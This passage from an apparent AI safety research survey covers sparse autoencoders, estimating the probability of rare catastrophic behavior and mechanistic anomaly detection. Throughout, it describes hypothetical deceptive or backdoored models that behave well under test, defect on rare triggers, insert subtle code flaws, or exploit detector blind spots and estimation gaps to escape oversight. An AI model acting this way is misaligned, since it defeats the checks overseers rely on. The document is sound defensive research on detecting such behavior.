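| 10 | 8.6 | Nearly 100% |

The threshold rises slowly as the behavior gets rarer. For one case in a trillion it is only 2.8 per nat.

A real explanation also makes errors on ordinary tokens, and the tilt gives more weight to the largest of those too. Suppose the ordinary errors are normally distributed around zero. If their standard deviation is 1 nat, the rare behavior begins to dominate at a tilt of about 1.5. If it is 2 nats, the tail of the ordinary errors outweighs the rare behavior at every tilt.

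Tilting can also expose a rare output, which a search for the worst input misses. In the earlier example, the model gives a harmful reply a probability of $10^{-6}$ on every prompt, and the explanation gives it $10^{-9}$. The log of the ratio between these probabilities is 6.9 nats. KL divergence weights each output's log ratio by the model's probability for that output, so the harmful reply hardly affects it. In a tilted average, the harmful reply begins to dominate at a tilt of about 2.

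This tilted average, known as the Rényi divergence of order $1+t$, also gives a bound on rates. If its value is $R$ and the explanation predicts behavior X at a rate $b$, the model's actual rate $a$ satisfies

$$a \le \big(b\,e^{R}\big)^{t/(1+t)}$$

With $b = 10^{-9}$, $t = 2$ and $R = 0.1$ nats, the actual rate is at most about 1.1 in a million. An ordinary mean KL divergence would have to be about 6 millionths of a nat to support nearly the same claim. An explanation can therefore have a much larger measured error and still support the claim.

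These bounds require the true tilted loss, but an evaluator usually has only a sample. If the sample doesn't include the rare case, that case gets no weight at any tilt, and as $t$ grows, the estimate approaches the largest error in the sample. Including a one-in-a-million case still takes millions of random inputs. For a single next token, the evaluator can sum over the whole vocabulary instead of sampling outputs, but there are far too many possible replies to sum over.

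### Specialized sparse autoencoders

Muhamed and colleagues tested reweighting as a way to train SAEs. They started with a general-purpose SAE of 16,384 features, trained on activations that a collection of web pages produced in Gemma-2b, a small open-weight language model. They took 9,200 tokens from physics papers as a seed, retrieved 13.9 million tokens of related text from the web collection and fine-tuned the SAE on that text.

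The test measured how well the model predicted physics text with the SAE spliced in. At similar numbers of active features, the specialized SAE did better than one fine-tuned on the whole web collection. Retrieval by similarity of meaning worked better than retrieval by shared words, which did especially poorly when the test switched from papers to physics instructions. Training repeatedly on the small seed helped with similar papers but hurt on the instructions, probably because the SAE had learned the format of the seed text. An evaluator with only a few examples of sabotage would face the same risk.

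They also checked whether the SAE had learned rare concepts. For each feature, they listed the ten tokens whose probability it raised most, then counted how many tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialized SAE covered a significantly higher share of the rare tokens, and many of those it covered were physics terms. This is a rough measure, since a feature can promote a word without representing the concept behind it.

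The most practical test used professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses on data in which every professor was male and every nurse was female. They then used SAE features to find and remove the classifier's reliance on gender. The table gives the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession.

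| SAEs | Gender features removed | Classifier also retrained |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialized | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General-purpose, cut to an eighth of the width | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialized, cut to an eighth of the width | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Muhamed and colleagues report a gain of 12.5 percentage points, from 76.0% to 88.5%. Retraining the classifier shrinks it to half a point. With smaller SAEs, much more of the gain remains after retraining, which suggests that specializing helps most when the general dictionary is missing relevant features. But each of the four groups makes up a quarter of the biographies in the test data, so none of them is rare there. The researchers also used gender labels to choose which features to remove, so they knew what they were looking for.

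Other researchers have also found that changing the training text helps. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on medical questions and explained about 15 to 20% more variance than general-purpose SAEs of the same size. A linear map also predicted less of the remaining error, as one would expect if the SAEs had missed fewer features.

Improving an SAE on one kind of text can make it worse on others. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, fine-tuned an SAE on United Nations debates. The variance it explained rose from about 69% to 85% on debates but fell from 72% to 52% on general web text. They then kept the original SAE unchanged and trained a small second one on the error it left on debates. Together, the two SAEs explained 77% of the variance on debates and still 72% on general text. For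 a safety evaluation, adding features this way is better than replacing old ones, because the danger may be somewhere the evaluator didn't expect.

### What tilted training achieved

Muhamed and colleagues used ordinary averaged losses for the biography test and the physics results described so far. They first tested the tilted loss on a million-parameter language model that writes children's stories. They trained two SAEs with 64 features each, one with the ordinary loss and one with a tilt of $10^9$. (The SAE loss combines squared error and a sparsity penalty, so this number isn't comparable with a tilt per nat.) The tilted SAE had a lower maximum error and reconstructed rare tokens better, but its average error was slightly higher. Its feature directions were also more varied.

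They then used tilted losses to fine-tune the physics SAE. A higher tilt shifted coverage towards rare tokens. However, they rescaled each curve to a total coverage of 100%, so part of the shift could come from covering fewer common tokens. Descriptions of the tilted SAE's features predicted more accurately where the features fired. But the published examples include features for the digit 0, equations and commas, so a feature that is easy to describe doesn't necessarily represent anything rare.

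The tilted SAEs matched ordinary specialized ones only within a limited range of sparsity, about 85 to 100 active features on physics text, and their reconstructions were worse outside it. Training can also be slower and numerically unstable at high tilts, and the broader features give less precise control over individual concepts.

Batch size also limits how much tilting can increase the weight of rare behavior. Muhamed and colleagues compute the tilted loss within each batch, and their physics batches had 4,096 tokens. A behavior that occurs on one token in a million would appear in about one batch in 244. Even an infinite tilt could only make it dominate that batch's update, raising its weight by a factor of at most 4,096.

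They also argue theoretically that tilting can shorten the total description of the data. They assume that tilting makes the features slightly less efficient for a common group of inputs and much more efficient for a rare group. The total gets shorter if tilting saves more bits on the rare group than it adds on the common one. For an example with 900 common and 100 rare inputs, they calculate a saving of 25.2 bits per feature. But the example understates the extra bits for each common input, which should be 0.060 instead of 0.031. With that corrected, the tilted version takes about 1.2 bits more per feature.

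The condition may hold for other numbers, but it gets much stricter as the group gets rarer. If the group makes up one input in a million, saving a full bit on each rare input makes up for a loss of only a millionth of a bit on each common one. Tilting may well increase the total number of bits, so the case for it is that rare errors can matter more than common ones.

### The lethality feature

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a modified SAE whose loss is calculated from a formula instead of from sampled activations. The method models each layer's activations as a sum of features that fire independently, and uses one layer's features to learn the next layer's. In principle, the calculation can include inputs too rare to appear in any training set. However, a loss can give too little weight to a dangerous feature even without a sampling problem.

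But this SAE minimizes a bound on KL divergence, which is an expectation. ARC gives the example of a "lethality" feature, which might help predict whether an AI system will do something catastrophic but be almost useless for modeling its behavior on typical inputs. Learning that feature would do little to reduce a loss based on an expectation. ARC wants a loss more sensitive to differences that affect the probability of catastrophe, and regards defining one precisely as a major open question.

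Tilting treats a rare harmless feature the same as an equally rare dangerous one. If a model stores a million obscure facts and the dictionary has room for a thousand more features, tilting gives no reason to add a feature for lethality rather than one for the name of a village. A loss that compared the explanation's predicted rate of catastrophe with the true rate would make that distinction, but an evaluator who already knew the true rate wouldn't need the loss.

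Another possibility is to weight a feature by its effect on a catastrophe detector, a program that judges whether the model's action would cause large-scale harm. ARC suggests building one from a weaker, trusted AI system given extra time to examine each action, but doesn't yet know how to make one reliable enough. Even with a good detector, a feature that matters only in combination with another might have almost no effect on ordinary inputs.

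### Knowing what to weight

The main objection to reweighting is that evaluators must already know what to weight. If they knew that a certain phrase triggered sabotage, they could test the model on that phrase directly, without measuring completeness. *Position* (2025) argues that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Choosing the weights by hand seems to give up that advantage.

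One reply is that evaluators only need to name a category of harm. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports a preliminary experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, in which even the SAE with 34 million features had few specific to biological weapons. The most relevant ones concerned materials for dangerous or illegal products in general. The researchers then added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training data. They didn't specify which features the SAE should learn, but it learned more specific ones, including one for passages about modifying pathogens.

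Weighting by category gives good support for claims about what knowledge a model contains, but weaker support for claims about when it will misbehave. Adding thousands of examples of insecure code should produce detailed features for insecure code. But if a certain date triggers sabotage and none of the examples contains that date, nothing in the training data would lead the SAE to learn the connection. Weighting by category also leaves out any harm that isn't on the list.

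A second approach compares two versions of a model, such as one before and one after fine-tuning, so the evaluator doesn't have to name the harm. The evaluator could weight each token by the KL divergence between the two versions' predictions. If fine-tuning changed the predictions on only 1% of tokens, all by about the same amount, a new one-in-a-million behavior would get 100 times its usual weight. This would suit a backdoor inserted during fine-tuning. But most of the remaining weight would go to harmless changes, such as a different tone. A behavior that both versions shared would get no weight, and neither would a new one whose trigger was missing from the sample.

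The evaluator could instead give more weight to tokens that a strong model predicts better than a weaker, trusted one. This follows Greenblatt's suggestion of testing explanations on problems that GPT-4 solved and GPT-3.5 didn't. It would keep an explanation from getting most of its score from grammar and common phrases, and would help with dangers that depend on new abilities. But sabotage may not require any new ability. If the evaluation text contains correct code where the strong model would insert a flaw, the strong model predicts that code worse than the weaker one does. Weights based on better prediction would then be zero where the strong model would insert the flaw. Weighting by any difference in prediction would fix this, but would also include more harmless disagreements.

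Training on the errors can also uncover missing features without anyone naming a topic. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) trains a sequence of SAEs, each on the error that the previous ones left. Later SAEs can learn features that the first one missed, because the features it captured have largely dropped out of the remaining error. But each SAE still minimizes an average squared error, so the sequence tends to capture the common and strong missing features first. Tilting the loss at each step might reduce that bias, as long as the data include the rare cases.

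None of these methods gives weight to an input that nobody has. ARC considers widening the evaluation distribution by adding noise to it. In the limit, a uniform distribution over all possible inputs must include every catastrophic one, although most of those would be unrealistic. Under that distribution, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a particular ten-token trigger would have a probability of $10^{-50}$. A tilt of about 11.5 per nat would be enough to make a 10-nat error on that trigger dominate, but no feasible sample would contain the trigger.

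ARC's other idea is to define the distribution by how a team of testers generates inputs with help from other AI systems. That should produce more realistic inputs, but a deceptive model might still have information the testers lack. It could behave dangerously only when given the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, which the testers can't produce in advance but the model predicts someone will eventually find. ARC hopes to handle such cases by understanding the input distribution as well as the model does, so that any information the model uses to predict the input also informs the evaluator's estimate.

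## Estimating the probability of rare behavior directly

A safety claim about catastrophes is usually a claim about how often they happen. An evaluator who could estimate that frequency directly wouldn't need a complete explanation of the model, or a score for how complete the explanation is. They could ignore every part of the model that doesn't affect the frequency.

ARC calls this task low probability estimation. Let $M$ be the model and $D$ a distribution over its inputs. Let $C$ be the catastrophe detector, which returns 1 if an output would cause a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The task is to estimate

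$$P_{x \sim D}\big[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,\big]$$

when this probability is too small for random sampling. Sampling would almost always return zero for such an event, whether its true probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

The Alignment Research Center counts a behavior as catastrophic only if it must never happen in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian doesn't qualify. The setup also assumes that running the detector on every output in deployment would cost too much, since otherwise the developer could block any output it flagged.

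### Why a deceptive model would stand out

Suppose a deceptive engineering assistant behaves well whenever it thinks someone is testing it. However good it is at recognizing tests, it will probably sometimes mistake one for a real opportunity. If that happens once in a trillion tests, testers will almost certainly never see it misbehave. But a benign assistant would design a working doomsday device far less often than that, because catastrophic actions are complex and very unlikely to happen by accident. If the benign rate were $10^{-40}$, we could underestimate the deceptive assistant's rate by a factor of a billion and still distinguish the two.

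A deceptive model could also defect at random, without trying to recognize tests. Models usually process far more inputs in deployment than in training, so a model that defected once in ten billion inputs might get through training unnoticed and still defect within days of release.

Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, imagines a model that checks on every input whether it is 2032 yet, and behaves normally until it is. Testers could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but other details, such as the name of the president, might reveal that the articles are fake. Hilton suggests choosing a distribution of inputs instead of a single input. If the testers fill in the doubtful details at random, a few of the resulting articles might pass the model's checks. Suppose the model checks three details, and a random choice passes each check independently one time in a thousand. Then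 one article in a billion would trigger the change in behavior. The testers would probably never find such an article, but an estimator that identified the three checks inside the model could multiply their probabilities to estimate how often the behavior occurs.

### Importance sampling

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared four estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. Their harmless stand-in for a catastrophe was the model outputting a particular target token. The models always output the token with the highest logit (the raw score that a model gives each token).

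They used eight input distributions, including random English words, hexadecimal characters and fragments of Python code ending in a colon. For each model and distribution, they picked 256 targets that the model outputs on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, usually too few for random sampling to find the target even once.

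Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution $q$ that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change. If $p$ is the original distribution, then

$$P_{x \sim p}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x) = t]\right]$$

where $t$ is the target and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model outputs the target only when the input contains a certain token, which happens once in a million inputs. An evaluator could sample from a distribution in which half of the inputs contain it. Each hit would then count for $10^{-6}/0.5$, or two in a million. Since half of the sample would be hits, the average would come out at one in a million.

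The difficulty is finding a good $q$. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling builds one position by position. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit, and calls the average of these estimates $s_i(x_i)$. It then sets

$$q_i(x_i) \propto p_i(x_i)\, e^{s_i(x_i)/T}$$

where the temperature $T$ controls how strongly the new distribution favors helpful tokens. The scores depend on the distribution and the distribution depends on the scores, so the method updates them in turn.

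Treating positions separately fails when tokens matter in combination, for instance if the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling avoids this problem by weighting each whole input by $e^{M_t(x)/T}$, where $M_t(x)$ is the target's logit. Because nobody can sample from the resulting distribution directly, the method takes a random walk through the inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to their probability under that distribution. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks.

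### Extrapolating from activations

Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event. The other two methods use only ordinary inputs and extrapolate from the activations or logits.

Gaussian Logit Difference is a simple baseline. For each sampled input, it records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit. It then fits a normal distribution to these differences and uses it to estimate how often the target's logit would be the highest.

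Quadratic Logit Decomposition takes the activation vector just before the output layer and splits it into two uncorrelated parts, one along a chosen direction and one containing everything else. It assumes the parts are independent, so any first part in the sample can be combined with any second part, and $n$ real inputs provide $n^2$ synthetic activation vectors. A sorting trick lets the method count the combinations that produce the rare behavior without checking each pair.

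For example, suppose the model outputs the target only when both parts take unusual values, each of which occurs on one input in 10,000. A sample of 65,000 would contain six or seven examples of each value but almost certainly no input with both. The method could still estimate the probability at about one in 100 million by recombining the parts. The method works best when both parts contribute about equally to the event, and Wu and Hilton chose the direction with this in mind.

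### What the comparison found

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a formula that depends only on the ratio between the true probability $p$ and the estimate $q$:

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

The score gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high, which suits a safety evaluation because underestimates are more dangerous. With squared error, $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-100}$ would be treated as almost the same.

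The two importance sampling methods did best, followed by Quadratic Logit Decomposition. The Gaussian baseline barely beat guessing the same number for every target, which is roughly how random sampling performs on events this rare. Of the two importance sampling methods, the position-by-position method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. The ranking also varied with the inputs. For example, the position-by-position method did much better on Spanish text, while the random walk did better on hexadecimal strings.

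These scores somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice. Several methods often returned zero, which would incur an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton fitted a correction to each method's estimates. They scored each target using a correction fitted to the other 255, whose true probabilities they knew. An evaluator estimating the chance of one real catastrophe would have no such set of known probabilities. The rarest targets also appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion runs, so their "true" probabilities are rough.

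Despite these results, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) remains more interested in extrapolation. Its paper *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, so importance sampling would estimate that code's probability as zero. Treating the output as random immediately gives a sensible estimate of $2^{-256}$.

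The two kinds of method also differ as training tools. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do in adversarial training. Training against an extrapolated estimate could lower the probability of a catastrophe even when nobody can find an input that triggers it. However, Quadratic Logit Decomposition uses very little of the model's internals, and Hilton says he hopes for methods that make much more use of the intermediate layers.

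### Following a distribution through the layers

ARC proposes layer-by-layer activation modeling, which treats the detector as extra layers on the end of the model, so that the two form one network that outputs 0 or 1. The estimator starts from the input distribution and approximates the distribution of each layer's activations in turn. In the simplest version, each approximation is a Gaussian whose mean and covariance are calculated from the previous layer. The estimate is the probability that the last distribution assigns to an output of 1.

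In ARC's illustration, the detector flags an action only if its representation is too large in 20 directions at once. If a separate feature of the model drives each direction, and each feature is active on one input in 100, the estimate is

$$\left(\frac{1}{100}\right)^{20} = 10^{-40}$$

No amount of sampling could produce an estimate like this, but the estimate depends entirely on the features being independent. If one cause controlled all 20, they would always be active together, and the true probability would be one in 100.

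A far weaker connection between the features would also make the estimate far too low. Suppose the features are independent except on one input in a trillion, where a trigger phrase activates all of them. The true probability is then about $10^{-12}$, which is $10^{28}$ times the estimate. The correlation between any two features is about $10^{-10}$, far too small to measure from samples. Even with the exact correlation, a Gaussian estimate would still be far too low, because such a small correlation barely changes the Gaussian probability that all 20 features are large.

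ARC gives a different example of the same weakness. A model's first layer computes $h(x)$, a complicated function that is 1 on half of all inputs, and its second layer computes $h(x)$ again and checks that the two answers agree. The check always passes, but an estimator that can't analyze $h$ treats the answers as independent coin flips and gives the check a 50% chance of passing. If a catastrophe required 40 such checks to pass, each with a different function, the estimator would put its probability at about one in a trillion when the true probability is 1.

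ARC considers the layer-by-layer framework fundamentally flawed because it doesn't keep track of how the model computed each piece of information. Modeling all the layers together is the obvious remedy, but it creates another problem. If the distribution includes combinations of activations that no input could produce, the estimator will predict that some of the model's consistency checks fail when they never do. If the distribution includes only possible combinations, the estimator can't assign a catastrophe any probability unless it has in effect found an input that causes one. ARC suggests estimating from summary statistics, such as means and correlations, without requiring that they belong to any actual distribution.

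### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Other researchers estimate rare behavior from the outputs alone. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, observe that a prompt that seems safe often has a small chance of producing a harmful reply. They measure this chance, called the elicitation probability, on a modest number of prompts and use the highest values to predict the maximum across a much larger deployment.

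Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that above some point the logarithm of the share of prompts exceeding a score falls along a straight line. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it. If the largest probability among the prompts is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies its exponent by the same fraction. In the made-up example below, the evaluator has measured the first two rows, where the exponent goes from −6 to −4. Multiplying by two thirds each time gives the remaining rows.

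| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | One in a million |
| 1,000 | One in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

They tested the method on two Claude models and their base versions, using prompts that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, most tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer or keyword. Forecasts of the worst prompt's probability were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

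*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why the forecasts lean towards caution. Fitting a line to the top ten scores overpredicts on average for nearly all practical evaluation and deployment sizes. However, this safety margin can vanish if the evaluation misses a rare group of especially dangerous prompts. If such a group makes up one prompt in 30,000, an evaluation with 1,000 prompts has a 97% chance of missing it, while a deployment with 100,000 would contain about three prompts from the group. The fitted line then describes only the ordinary prompts and doesn't account for the group. Prompts containing a backdoor's trigger are an extreme example of such a group.

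Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model to make its failures easier to forecast. Their first version often made models predictable by making them worse, so the corrected version blocks any update that would raise the risk on a prompt. It substantially reduced forecast errors without harming performance in two small experiments, one with a language model guarding a password and one with a navigation task. But the training data included examples of the rare dangerous group, so the method helps with failures the developer can already produce, which don't include those caused by a secret trigger.

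### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Jones and colleagues note that measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues reduce the compute needed by using importance sampling over replies instead of prompts. They first gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. The table shows the share of requests that produced a harmful reply when each model answered once with its most likely tokens, and the share that produced at least one harmful reply among 10,000 random ones.

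| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To estimate the probability that the model replies harmfully to a given request, the method first creates an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations that weakens its tendency to refuse. It samples replies from this version, uses another language model to judge which are harmful, and weights each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Replies that the original would almost never write get tiny weights, which makes the estimate unreliable if the two models differ too much. To reduce this difference, the method blends the unsafe model's predictions with the original's, or lets the unsafe model write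 only the first few tokens, and searches for the combination that works best.

This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy. It could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies, whereas ordinary sampling would have only a 5% chance of finding even one harmful reply among that many. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts.

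Using these estimates, Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording can greatly change the risk. Phi-4's estimated chance of helping someone make another person feel inferior because of their gender was 5 in a trillion for the original wording and 1.5 in a thousand for the worst of 25 paraphrases. An estimate for a single prompt is therefore a poor guide to the risk in deployment, but estimates for a sample of paraphrases predicted the highest risk among the remaining paraphrases fairly well.

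The very low estimates deserve less trust than the rest. The comparison with ordinary sampling excluded every request for which none of 10,000 ordinary replies was harmful, so it tested the method mainly on probabilities of one in 10,000 or more. No similar comparison supports the estimate of 5 in a trillion, although ordinary sampling confirmed that the riskiest paraphrases produce harmful replies.

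Importance sampling also works only if the unsafe version misbehaves in the same ways as the original. Schwarzer and Niekum make the general point that importance sampling has to cover every region where failures occur. Weakening refusals makes a model more willing to answer harmful requests, but if the original model's rare failure is to slip a subtle flaw into code, the unsafe version may do so no more often, and the estimate will then usually be zero. The evaluator also needs access to the model's weights.

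### The matching sampling principle

None of these methods estimates a probability from an understanding of how the model works. ARC believes that it should always be possible to do so at least as well as sampling does. In Eric Neyman's *ARC progress update*, this conjecture is the matching sampling principle. For any network, there should be an explanation, roughly no longer than the network's own parameters, that lets an estimator do the following:

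- run in about the time it takes to run the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs
- have a squared error no larger than sampling would have with that many inputs
- reach its answer by deduction from the network's structure

The explanation is input for an algorithm, so it doesn't have to make sense to a person. ARC expects explanations of real networks to be far too complex for anyone to follow.

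Neyman's argument for the principle uses a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a simple analysis predicts 50%. Testing about 10,000 random inputs would reveal the difference. If it comes from structure, such as several gates sharing an input, the explanation can describe that structure. The difference could also be luck. For example, the output might depend only on the first ten bits and happen to be 1 for slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation can then list the bits that matter, and the estimator can test their combinations. If it has time for only 512, it can assume that half of the rest give 1. Its typical error would be about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for sampling 512 random inputs.

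As stated, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closes it by requiring the estimator to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network. In a stronger version of the principle, an algorithm that monitors training, with resources similar to those used for training, could also find the explanation.

One bold prediction of the principle is that an algorithm could estimate how often one chess program beats another without playing any games between them. Accurate estimates for a network of unknown origin are computationally infeasible in general, and the principle doesn't guarantee them. ARC's example is a model that misbehaves when its input satisfies a logical formula made of many clauses. A random input satisfies each three-variable clause with probability $7/8$, so with 100 clauses the natural estimate is $(7/8)^{100}$, or about 1.6 in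 a million. This estimate is correct on average for formulas chosen at random, but it could be badly wrong if training had selected a formula that inputs often satisfy. Correcting it would require information about how the formula was selected.

### Random networks and trained ones

ARC's main success so far is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* estimates the average output of a network with random weights when its inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. The method, cumulant propagation, tracks the mean and covariance of each layer's activations, plus higher-order statistics that describe how far the activations depart from a Gaussian. If it tracks statistics up to order $K$ in a network of width $n$, the squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$.

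For a fixed depth and a small enough target error $\varepsilon$, the best version takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, while sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The proof covers polynomial activation functions. In experiments with the more common ReLU function at width 256, the method was about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times more efficient with four. With eight, it was less efficient than sampling at $K = 4$. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the method is often slower than sampling because ARC hasn't optimized the code.

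The results for rare events are even better. The last layer was changed so that the average output became the probability of exceeding a high threshold. Using as much compute as 5,695 random samples, the method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error below 30%. With the same compute, random sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for anything rarer than about one in 6,000. The method outperformed every alternative down to probabilities of roughly two in 100 million.

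This is evidence that one can deduce a rare event's probability without observing the event. But random networks are the easiest case, because their activations are nearly Gaussian and no particular higher-order pattern matters much. Training can make a few such patterns very important, and a method that tracks only low-order patterns would miss them. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update the explanation after each training step, which ARC expects to be much harder. Its researchers have made partial progress on two-layer networks in which training changes only the second layer, but they can't yet match sampling on the 432-parameter AlgZoo model.

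If the inductive step worked, developers could train a model directly on the estimate. Ordinary training may never sample a dangerous event and so never penalize it, whereas an estimate could account for the event in every update. In a first demonstration, the researchers used this method to train a tiny network to imitate a random one, slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. One risk is that a model can lower the estimate by becoming harder to estimate rather than safer.

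### If the detector is wrong

Every method here estimates how often the detector fires, which may differ from how often catastrophes happen. Some detector errors are tolerable. For example, if the detector recognizes only one catastrophe in a thousand, a deceptive model's rate of $10^{-12}$ will be estimated as $10^{-15}$, still far above a benign model's rate. But if the detector can never recognize some kind of catastrophe, a deceptive model that can predict this can cause that kind at any rate and still get the same estimate as a benign model.

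False alarms are just as serious when the probabilities are this small. A detector might misjudge some harmless actions, much as image classifiers make absurd mistakes on carefully altered pictures. If a benign model produced such an action on one input in 100 million, false alarms would be far more common than a deceptive model's dangerous actions, which might occur on one input in a trillion. To make the detector more reliable, ARC would let it question the model about its plan, look for inconsistencies and run experiments. But ARC has given this problem a lower priority because it thinks estimation is more likely to fail.

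### Choosing the inputs

Any estimate depends on the input distribution, and methods that work from the weights need a mathematical description of that distribution. Wu and Hilton use inputs made of independent tokens, which are nothing like real text. One could instead use a second language model to generate the inputs from random numbers and analyze the two models as a single network. The event needs a formal definition too. Wu and Hilton suggest that "the model writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4, given the code and asked whether it contains bugs, ends its answer with "yes". An estimator that works from the weights would then have to analyze the generator and GPT-4 as well as the model being studied.

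Distribution shift raises the required precision further. If an attacker can make a trigger a billion times more common in deployment than in evaluation ($W = 10^9$), ensuring that its deployment rate is below one in 10 million requires showing that its evaluation rate is below $10^{-16}$. Ordinary testing would need about 30 quadrillion trials, so only some form of estimation could support the claim.

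A listener at Hilton's talk asked why the probability of catastrophe on an ordinary distribution should be informative about an adversarial one. Hilton replied that adversarial training has the same difficulty, because testers must come up with plausible situations either way, but he wasn't sure that this fully answered the question. His approach does make the testers' job easier, since they only have to define a distribution that includes the dangerous input. It can even be one that nobody can sample from, such as all inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros. But the more widely they spread the distribution to make sure it includes the trigger, the smaller the probability they have to estimate accurately. At $10^{-16}$, overlooking a correlation like the one among the 20 features would be enough to make a dangerous model look safe.

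## Checking the residual on each input

Estimating the probability of rare dangerous behavior in advance requires a distribution that includes the inputs that trigger it. A developer can avoid choosing a distribution by checking the residual on each input as it arrives. The residual can then be large on average, as long as it can't cause harm on the current input.

One way to ensure this is to run the explanation in place of the model. The other is mechanistic anomaly detection, which keeps the model running but flags any input where the explanation of its normal behavior no longer accounts for the output.

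### Running the explanation

If an explanation is a complete program for predicting the next token, developers can run it in place of the model to answer users. A backdoor in the model that the explanation omits then can't affect the answers, however common its trigger becomes.

Running the explanation instead of the model lowers performance. If an explanation of GPT-4 does only as well as GPT-3.5, the developer could have trained a weaker model instead. Running the explanation is worthwhile only if people understand it much better than they would that weaker model.

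The explanation also has to replace the whole network, not just one layer as a spliced-in SAE does. The explanation may itself contain the dangerous behavior. The dictionaries in *LLM Forensics* included features that switched the model's language when activated, so a program built from them could reproduce the backdoor.

A compromise is to run both programs and compare them. Let $P(y \mid s)$ and $Q(y \mid s)$ be the probabilities that the model and the explanation give to a whole reply $y$ after prompt $s$. The developer releases the model's reply only if

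$$P(y \mid s) \le e^{\tau}\, Q(y \mid s)$$

for some threshold $\tau$. Adding this up over all harmful replies shows that the chance of releasing one is at most $e^{\tau}$ times the chance that the explanation would have written one. If the explanation would sabotage a task once in a trillion attempts and $\tau$ is 7, the developer releases sabotage at most about once in a billion. This bound holds for each prompt separately, including one with a trigger, provided the explanation is that safe on that prompt.

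The test would reject many good replies. If the mean KL divergence is 0.1 nats per token, the log of $P/Q$ averages 100 nats over a 1,000-token reply, and a threshold of 7 nats would reject nearly every reply. To pass most replies, the mean KL divergence would have to be no more than a few thousandths of a nat per token. The developer could send the explanation's own reply whenever the model's reply fails, but then most of the replies users receive would come from the explanation.

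### How mechanistic anomaly detection works

Comparing outputs also penalizes the model for being better than the explanation. Mechanistic anomaly detection compares reasons instead. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows) illustrates it with a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. A diamond can look safe on camera because it is safe, or because a thief has left a fake in its place. The procedure has four steps:

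1. Collect a trusted set of inputs on which the diamond looks safe because it really is.
2. Explain, from the model's weights and the inputs, why the model predicts a safe-looking diamond on this set. The reason might be that the model represents a stable arrangement of atoms, which reflects light the same way in every frame.
3. When a new input leads to the same prediction, test whether this explanation still accounts for it.
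4. If it doesn't, flag the input. The developer can then block the action, investigate, or take the model offline and retrain it on that input.

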